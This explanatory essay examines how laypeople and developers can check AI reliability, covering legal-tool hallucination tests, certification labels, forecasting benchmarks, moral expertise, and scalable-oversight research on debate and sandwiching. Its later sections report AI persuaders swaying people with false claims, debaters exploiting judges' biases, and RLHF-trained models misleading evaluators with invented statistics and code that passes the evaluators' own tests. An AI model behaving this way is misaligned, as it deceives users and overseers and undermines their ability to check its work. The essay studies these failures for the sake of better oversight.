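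LexisNexis's claim could still be true in a narrow sense, because its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Someone who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong. LexisNexis later said it was promising hallucination-free links, "not perfection", but a lawyer who saw the advertisement could easily have expected more.

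Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so their figures don't show how often a lawyer would get a hallucination in ordinary use. The tools have also changed since 2024. But the test was more than good enough to refute a broad claim to have eliminated hallucinations, which is much easier than estimating an error rate.

Getting access was harder. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' requests three times and granted access only after they had published their first results. Its Westlaw tool then had the highest hallucination rate of the three. The researchers also had to paste in every question by hand, partly because LexisNexis's terms of use prohibit automated access. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that limited access makes it easier for developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform. Companies usually justify the limits by citing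 trade secrets, privacy and security. Some of these reasons may be valid, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones are.

### Testing with the vendor's permission

Vals, an American company that evaluates AI systems, got better access by asking for the vendors' consent. Its *VLAIR* (2025) compares three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers who weren't allowed to use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, which the vendors didn't see in advance. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

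The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT and the legal products were about equal at 80%, but the legal products cited better sources. These figures aren't comparable with those of Magesh and colleagues, because the products, questions and scoring were different. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep looking for a better answer.

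The greater problem is that Vals lets vendors withdraw before it publishes the results. According to Artificial Lawyer, at least one major vendor took the test and then didn't want its results shown. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the published comparison, but they may not have taken part. Vals also discloses that at least one company it tested is its customer.

If vendors can withdraw their results before publication, the published scores can look better than the field as a whole. Suppose half of the vendors who take a test do well, and that 90% of those and 40% of the others agree to publication. Good products would then make up 69% of the published results. Only 14% of the vendors that withdrew would have done well, but readers can't use that figure if they can't tell which vendors withdrew and which never entered. Vendors may also stay out for reasons other than a poor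 product. Artificial Lawyer mentions complaints that results are out of date after three months, and suggests that a famous brand has more to lose from finishing one point behind.

The academic researchers could publish whatever they found but had trouble getting access, while Vals got access by giving vendors a veto. An intermediary with a legal right of access could avoid both problems.

### What the main AI testers and rules cover

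Several bodies test advanced AI, and governments have begun to regulate it. The table shows what each body or measure mainly covers and its main weakness for someone with an everyday question.

| Body or measure | Main subject | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards (reports published with new models) | Dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and some factual errors | Developers are judging their own products |
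| METR | The length of tasks that models can complete, mostly in software | Few tasks resemble the public's questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks | It can't stop a company from releasing a model |
| Epoch AI | General capabilities, including hard mathematics | OpenAI funded one of its best-known tests |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Safety of the most advanced models | They are there by the companies' choice |
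| EU powers over general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright and large-scale risks | They set no accuracy standard for everyday answers |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls and outside auditors | It is voluntary |

None of these vouches for the accuracy of a chatbot's everyday answers. System cards come closest, because they often include tests of factual errors, but the developer chooses the tests and writes the report. The patient would learn more from the academic studies of drug questions, even though those studies are dated.

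A clean result on a test for dangerous capabilities is almost no evidence that a model is accurate. A model that lacks the chemistry knowledge to help a poisoner would pass such a test, and might give terrible advice about a drug such as verapamil for the same reason. These tests are worth doing because the possible harm is so large, but people could easily mistake "tested for safety" for "safe to rely on".

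In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embed evaluators in their companies. These evaluators should have much better access than Magesh and colleagues did. The evaluators' independence will depend on who selects and pays them, and on whether they can publish unfavorable findings. If a company could veto publication, outsiders would face the same problem as with the Vals results.

The EU has the strongest penalties on this list. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers a good reason to keep their documents in order, but one wrong answer about two drugs wouldn't by itself break the rules.

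Two California bills, as proposed in 2025, dealt with those who vouch for AI. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and let people report an auditor's misconduct, which might give auditors something to lose. SB 813 would let private organisations certify AI systems and give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, since any certificate would bring the same protection. The state would have to remove lenient certifiers for a certificate to mean much.

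### Whether labels change people's trust

A good test helps the public only if people understand the result, and the evidence on AI labels is mixed. Scharowski et al. (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. They conclude that labels can communicate that a system is trustworthy and ease worries about privacy and data protection.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, although trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This seems sensible, because a seal from an unknown body is weak evidence, but it means a new certifier would first have to earn a reputation. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

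Some labels may fail to increase trust because people don't understand them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a 2008 study in which labels had no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't know what the labels meant. It also cites research on online shops, where seals did increase trust.

Another explanation is that labels work only on systems people are unsure about. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because the system already seems trustworthy. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a slightly different version, in which labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. In either version, a label might make little difference to people who already trust a fluent chatbot.

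The wording of a label can lead people to assume qualities that nobody has tested. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly change their judgments of three specific situations, but people who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and were more inclined to see it as benevolent. "Reliable" therefore seems the better word for a seal based on accuracy tests, since those tests don't measure good intentions.

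Warnings can also change people's opinion of an AI without protecting them from its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe ones. A label identifying the system only as an AI made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed its sycophancy made people trust it less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

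Even the changes in opinion were small. The largest was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust. In a random pair of one person who saw the warning and one who saw no label, the person who saw the warning would be less trusting only about 55% of the time.

A seal may also reduce trust if the product disappoints. The vendor blog OwnYourAI summarises an experiment in which people lost more trust in an unreliable AI system if it had been certified, because the certificate had raised their expectations. This is second-hand evidence from a company with a commercial interest. If the finding is right, a careless certifier could also damage trust in the seals of careful ones.

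More trust is useful only if it goes to the more accurate chatbots. In a better experiment, researchers would put a truthful seal on an accurate chatbot but not on an inaccurate one, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted from each. They could also ask people what they thought the seal covered. A patient who saw a seal for passing a cybersecurity test might reasonably assume that someone had checked the medical advice too.

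### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader system of checks for "epistemic agents", AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human direction and affect what other people and systems believe. An example would be an AI agent that gathers medical studies and rewrites an online encyclopedia. All eight authors work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so their employer sells the kind of product they want to make trustworthy.

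They want such agents to have three properties. The first is demonstrated competence, with minimum standards agreed in each field before the agents are widely used. Testers would also check whether a system keeps its knowledge consistent as facts change. If it receives news of a new pope, for example, it should check whether its answers about the Catholic Church's views still hold.

The second property is falsifiability. An agent should show the evidence for a conclusion, explain how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state what would make the conclusion wrong. For the patient, a useful answer might be "this is safe unless your other drug depends on CYP3A", which she could check with a pharmacist. The third is what Marchal and colleagues call epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as telling the truth, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising mistaken claims.

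They also propose credentials that would identify an agent's developer, its model version and the main data it learned from. With these, Ceylan and colleagues could have confirmed which version of GPT-5 they were testing. A credential can prove which model produced an answer, but the answer might still be wrong. When two agents disagree, a third could examine their records and decide between them, though this would work less well if all three tended to make the same mistakes.

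The proposal also calls for libraries, universities and cultural organisations to maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of information that humans have vetted. The public would help decide how many errors are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law. Developers would publicly log major updates and retract false outputs. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the rules might not be legitimate if AI developers simply imposed them.

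The proposal lists several difficulties, including the known weaknesses of explanations and reasoning traces. Tracking who created what could also threaten privacy. Enforcement is a more basic difficulty, because the proposal describes a trustworthy system in detail but is much vaguer about who could keep an untrustworthy one off the market. A company could adopt the credentials and logs, which are mostly technical, and leave the error limits for later.

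### One official checker or several competing ones

An AI system could also act as the intermediary, for example by checking claims before people see them. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against giving a central AI system this job. It defines knowledge intermediaries as those who specialise in passing information from experts to citizens, and "external trust" as the trust that non-experts place in experts' information. Its main objection is that establishing the system's reliability would be circular. To know that an AI fact-checker is reliable, its designers must know that the claims it flags are false, but if they rely on the fact-checker to identify false claims, they have no independent way to know this.

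Designers can partly avoid this circularity by testing the checker on claims that experts have already settled. But according to the paper, these tend to be the easy ones, so doing well on them is weak evidence that the checker is reliable on disputed claims. Designers also can't test more than a small sample of the checker's decisions.

The paper therefore prefers many human intermediaries who challenge one another. The legal tools are a good example. Academics tested the vendors' claims, and a trade publication reported that a vendor had kept its results out of a later test. No single body did all the checking, but lawyers still learned more than the companies had told them.

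Competition can also change an intermediary's incentives. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 for approving a chatbot and would lose $1 million in future business if someone exposed the approval as careless. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the expected loss is only $20,000, so a careless approval is still profitable. If rival testers raise the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the certifier earns. This works only if the rivals have access to the chatbot and customers care about the rivals' findings.

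Intermediaries may disagree, which would leave the patient choosing between two testers instead of two experts. Her choice would be easier if both had published their questions, the model version and who paid for the test, since she can compare these without knowing any pharmacology. She could at least see whether either tester had asked about drug interactions.

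## Advice, forecasts and contested questions

A pharmacist could settle the patient's question about verapamil today. But people also ask chatbots whether house prices will fall, whether to take a job in another city, and whether it is wrong to move a reluctant parent into a care home. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives. Someone who takes the job never finds out how staying would have gone. With moral questions, people may not even agree on what would show that an answer is right.

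### Scoring forecasts

Like Goldman's eclipse, a forecast becomes checkable when the day comes. Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the Brier score measures how far these were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.25. Their hit rates would be the same, because a hit rate only counts how often the outcome a forecaster called more likely happened.

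Track records take a long time to build. Suppose a user wants to know whether an AI system is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions or only 60%. To set a test that a 70% system passes 80% of the time and a 60% system passes only 5% of the time, she would need about 140 resolved questions and a pass mark of about 95 right answers. At one question a week, this would take nearly three years. Telling 65% from 60% would take about 580 questions. Few people will run such tests themselves, but forecasting tournaments can do it for them.

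### AI forecasters and human ones

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), tests AI systems on questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from data such as share prices. FRI compares the AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), found that the best models did worse than superforecasters.

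By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that the superforecasters were still ahead on those questions in spring 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059 for the best AI. The gap is roughly the difference between giving an 80% chance and a 76% chance to whatever then happened.

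"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so FRI has to adjust for how hard each set was. FRI says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of the objections it reports are sound. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that testers enter new AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard,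 but by April only one still did.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which it combines the best bots from earlier rounds and compares them with about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). Metaculus headlined its results for early 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). A later forum review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that claims of parity with superforecasters conflicted with Metaculus's leaderboard. These tournaments are small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) counts only 48 questions in Metaculus's series that allow a comparison between AI and people. With 48 questions, the hit-rate test would pass a 70% system only about 40% of the time. Comparing Brier scores on the same questions provides more information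 per question, but 48 questions is still a small sample.

For a novice, the more relevant comparison may be between an AI system's forecast and her own guess. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median forecast from members of the public fell from second to 22nd place on ForecastBench in a year, as AI systems overtook it. But the best entries are more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. Its record is therefore little evidence of how well a chatbot that answers in one go can forecast.

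On market questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters, including the AI systems, the current market price, which is a crowd's estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar result on 400 past questions, where only the paper's own method significantly beat a simple baseline built on the crowd's estimate and past frequencies. If a market covers her question, a user can look up the price herself and will probably do about as well as the AI systems.

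### Why long-range forecasts are different

A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so the ranking mostly reflects events in the near future. Over short periods, a forecaster can do well by predicting that little will change. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any month. A forecaster who always predicts that it will survive will be right 99% of the time about the next month, but only 30% of the time about the next ten years. A user who saw only the monthly forecasts would think the forecaster was an excellent judge of politics.

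A model's long-range forecasts tend to be wrong together. If it wrongly assumes that energy will stay cheap, its ten-year forecasts for wages, house prices and air travel could all be wrong for that one reason. Many such forecasts would then provide much less evidence of the model's reliability than the same number of unrelated ones. By the time anyone could score them, the developer would have replaced the model several times. A good short-range record is still some evidence that a system weighs information sensibly, but a user asking about the 2040s can't treat the system's short-range accuracy as the chance that its answer is right.

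### Personal advice

People who follow a chatbot's advice don't see how the alternative would have turned out, so even a hundred good outcomes wouldn't show that the advice was better than its opposite. Someone who takes a job in another city because a chatbot recommended it may be happy there a year later and credit the advice, but she might have been happier if she had stayed.

Researchers can get around this by giving advice to a random group of people and comparing them with everyone else. The comparison measures the average effect of the advice, but not whether it was right for any one person. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17% of them used it, but the main analysis compared everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from the rest. Patients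 with access were less satisfied overall, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. Some of these estimates are imprecise. The results also don't show that the chatbot gave bad advice, since a patient who rightly questions a prescription may benefit even if the appointment is more awkward.

High satisfaction is just as hard to interpret. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial of AI agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, which was offered to 5,960 American adults. People who used these agents were more likely to feel prepared and satisfied than people who used an ordinary chatbot, but clinicians rated the medical safety of both about equally high, so the extra satisfaction didn't reflect safer advice. Participants also answered the survey right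 after the conversation, before they could find out at the appointment whether they had prepared well. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that brief chatbot conversations lifted people's mood more than writing in a journal did, which is a benefit but not evidence of good advice.

Follow-up studies can detect later effects, but they often lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, and reached only 439 of them about a year later. After adjusting statistically for the dropouts, the researchers linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being. But participants chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, so unhappiness may have led some of them to it.

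Dropouts can badly distort a study of advice. Suppose half of all users were glad they had followed a chatbot's advice, and a follow-up survey was answered by 50% of them but only 24% of the other users. The response rate would be 37%, as in the Character.AI study, and 68% of respondents would say they were glad.

### Recognising a moral expert

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need moral advice can't tell who is qualified to give it. He called this the credentials problem. It takes moral judgment to recognise good moral advice, and the same judgment to assess the reasons an expert gives for it. Cholbi thought that only people with enough moral judgment not to need an expert could identify one. Socrates made much the same point about doctors, but non-experts can at least judge a doctor by whether patients recover.

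In the podcast episode *Are there moral experts*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath says that moral expertise is hard to check independently. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside, or judge a cobbler by whether the shoes last. But if the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard disagree, a listener can only use her own moral judgment to decide who is right. McGrath considers this a difference of degree, since people may have some indirect evidence about who is more reliable.

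In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen extends the problem beyond morality. He calls a field a cognitive island if its results mean nothing to outsiders and no field that outsiders can judge depends on it. Particle physics meets only the first condition. A novice can't follow it, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Morality and art criticism may meet both.

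Nguyen nevertheless rejects Cholbi's conclusion that moral experts are useless. Most people are neither complete novices nor perfect judges, so they can use their partial competence to find someone better. A person who knows that he misjudges racial matters can trust a friend whose judgment he has found sound on other matters. If an adviser keeps raising arguments that he hadn't thought of and that he accepts on reflection, her judgment is probably better than his.

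This works just as smoothly for someone whose judgment is bad. A racist will find other racists wise, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or bad faith. He also thinks people who disagree deeply about morality will never agree on how to certify experts. If so, the intermediaries who test chatbots on drug questions would have no agreed answer key for moral ones.

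Chatbots could make people more likely to hear their own views echoed back. A user can try several and keep the one whose views she finds sensible, and a sycophantic chatbot will move towards her views without being asked. Following the majority isn't a safe alternative. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) notes that if he treated everyone's moral judgment as equal to his own, he would have to become highly confident that human cloning is wrong just because a large majority in a Gallup poll said so.

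Sherman replies to McGrath that even if nobody can identify moral experts, people can sometimes tell that one side is more likely to be mistaken, because it relies on false claims or bad arguments, or has a financial interest. McGrath accepts that opponents of slavery had good reason to distrust the judgment of people who profited from it, but she asks whether any current controversy is as one-sided.

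### Persuasion and accuracy

Nguyen's way of finding a better judge depends on the user being persuaded for good reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that she would be. In its first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

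| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

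The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments that support this explanation. In them, filling messages with facts mattered more than tailoring them to the listener or using a larger model.

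Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for 75%, though with only 13 groups the difference is weak evidence. The listeners' ratings are stronger evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some AI systems were more accurate on average than the humans.

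This makes a convincing argument weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose an ordinary person can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A listener who starts out 50% confident in a claim should become 67% confident after hearing a convincing case for it. If an AI can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, her confidence should rise only to 53%. The better a source is at arguing for any claim, true or false, the less its arguments help a listener tell which side is right. The AI also didn't choose which side to argue for, so the quality of its argument wasn't even evidence of what it would otherwise have answered.

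Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and people may resist more in ordinary life. But someone who asks an AI whether to take a job may decide that evening, before the effect wears off.

### Checks that need no agreed answer

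A user who asks a chatbot for the strongest case against its answer should ask for the same number of points on each side, since the longer list could sway her by length alone. Asking for three short points might also remove some of the AI's advantage, though Hackenburg and colleagues set the limits in their tests themselves rather than having listeners request them.

She can also separate the facts in a moral question from the values. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* explains that many ethical dilemmas in hospitals depend on facts, such as whether a patient is in pain or able to make decisions. The daughter who asks about a care home can check in the usual ways how often her father has fallen, what care at home would cost and what he wants. If a chatbot gets these facts wrong, she has reason to discount its verdict. The family still has to decide how much his independence should count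 against his safety.

Another useful test is to reword the question. If she describes the same facts once as the daughter and once as the father, and the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, its support is worth very little. Forecasts allow a stricter test, because the chances that something will and won't happen should add up to 100%. If a system gives a 70% chance that house prices will fall next year and, in another conversation, a 45% chance that they won't, at least one of those figures must be wrong. Passing such tests proves much less than failing them, because consistent answers can still be wrong. Sherman concedes, for example, that most defences of slavery could probably have been made logically consistent.

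## Experiments in which people judge AI systems more capable than they are

A company that trains a chatbot can face the same difficulty as the patient, because post-training relies partly on people's ratings and raters can't reward accuracy they don't recognise. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. To study this problem, researchers need people who are less capable than the model at the task, and a way to check afterwards whether those people judged it correctly.

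### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which a model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by questioning or retraining it, without help from the experts or their writings. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result, and if it is poor, the non-experts try another method. The goal is to find a method that works the first time, because eventually there may be no experts who can score the result.

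Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version in which people could interact with the model only by chatting, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered difficult exam questions. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of around 5,000 words, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

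| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. They used techniques that a lay user could also use. They asked the model about individual facts before mentioning the whole question, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and requested quotations they could find in the story.

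But the model also made people overconfident. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. The experiment was also small, with four people per task after the researchers excluded one unusually good performer from each group. Unlike the patient, participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could have helped them learn which methods worked.

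*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software. Non-experts describe the program they want in ordinary language, a model writes it, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates it.

### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured method in 2018, called debate:

1. Two equally capable AI systems, usually copies of one model, receive opposing answers to a question.
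2. Each argues for its answer and attacks the other's claims over several rounds.
3. A judge who lacks the key information or expertise reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner, so both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

The three researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. Debate could also make checking much easier. A user who spot-checks a few claims will often miss the false ones, but an opponent who knows the subject can point to a false claim, and the judge then has to check only that one. Using equally capable debaters also reduces Goldman's worry that the better debater will beat the better-informed one.

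This fails if the opponent can't find the mistake either. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest debater has time to examine 50. If every step looks equally plausible, the honest debater has a 5% chance of finding the wrong one. It may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge why. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Theorists have proposed more complicated forms of debate to deal with them. The trials with human judges described below used short exchanges, so they can't show how people would handle obfuscated arguments.

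### Trials with human judges

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. The early results depended on who could see the evidence, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. One plausible reason for the difference is that a debater with a hidden text can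 give the judge new evidence as well as arguments.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The study compared AI debate with advice from a single AI adviser. GPT-4o filled all of these roles, using scientific sources, and judges could ask questions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was clear among judges with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be chance.

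Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser. Judges who heard only one adviser would have scored better, at 0.25, by always answering 50%.

Debate may lose its advantage over a single adviser when that adviser is usually right. The results imply that people sided with the single adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 80% of the time, about 75% of their final answers would be correct, which is more than they achieved with debate. On the same assumption, the single adviser would lead to more correct answers than debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate therefore seems most useful to an overseer who fears that a system will often argue for wrong answers, and it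 may be less useful to someone whose chatbot is usually right about drug interactions.

Carro and colleagues ran a harder test with 507 people and no hidden text. The topics were obscure scientific and technological developments, and participants were selected so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate condition, while with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

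The rise of 16 points is less impressive than it sounds, because judges would have gained nine points by guessing at random. The percentages imply that this condition had 92 judges, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Debate clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but the result doesn't show that they ended up much better than chance. More confident judges were right more often, and three quarters of the post-debate judgments made with at least 85% confidence were correct. Combining several judges' answers by vote also helped, but letting the judges discuss the debate before voting did not.

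Developers would like to use weaker AI models as judges because human judgments are slow and expensive. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggests a possible explanation based on tests with code and logic problems. Debate helped AI judges when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement. If this also holds for people, the patient who asks for the case against an answer may not need a long argument, but she would still have to check the critique's claims.

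### Style and speaking order

Debaters who learn to win might learn to exploit judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, add jargon or fallacies, or rely on whatever the judge had heard first. The 369 judges earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

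These changes moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30% of judges could identify which side had used such a style, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

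Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking first may be a large advantage, but the speaking order was fixed for each of the four stories, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may just have been easier to solve. Either way, the average is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects.

### Training on people's approval

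In the detective stories, the researchers told the AI which style to use. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would become misleading without such an instruction. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on people's ratings. The team trained small models on story questions and programming problems, using automatic scores designed to imitate people's approval. People then checked answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

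| Training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, scores based on people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, scores based on chatbot users' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, scores based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. Before training, a model might defend one option and end up arguing for the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the program the model had written before training passed 58.3%.

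In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the set-up. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the program that scored the answers was never given the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three versions and didn't rerun the human part. They also said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result.

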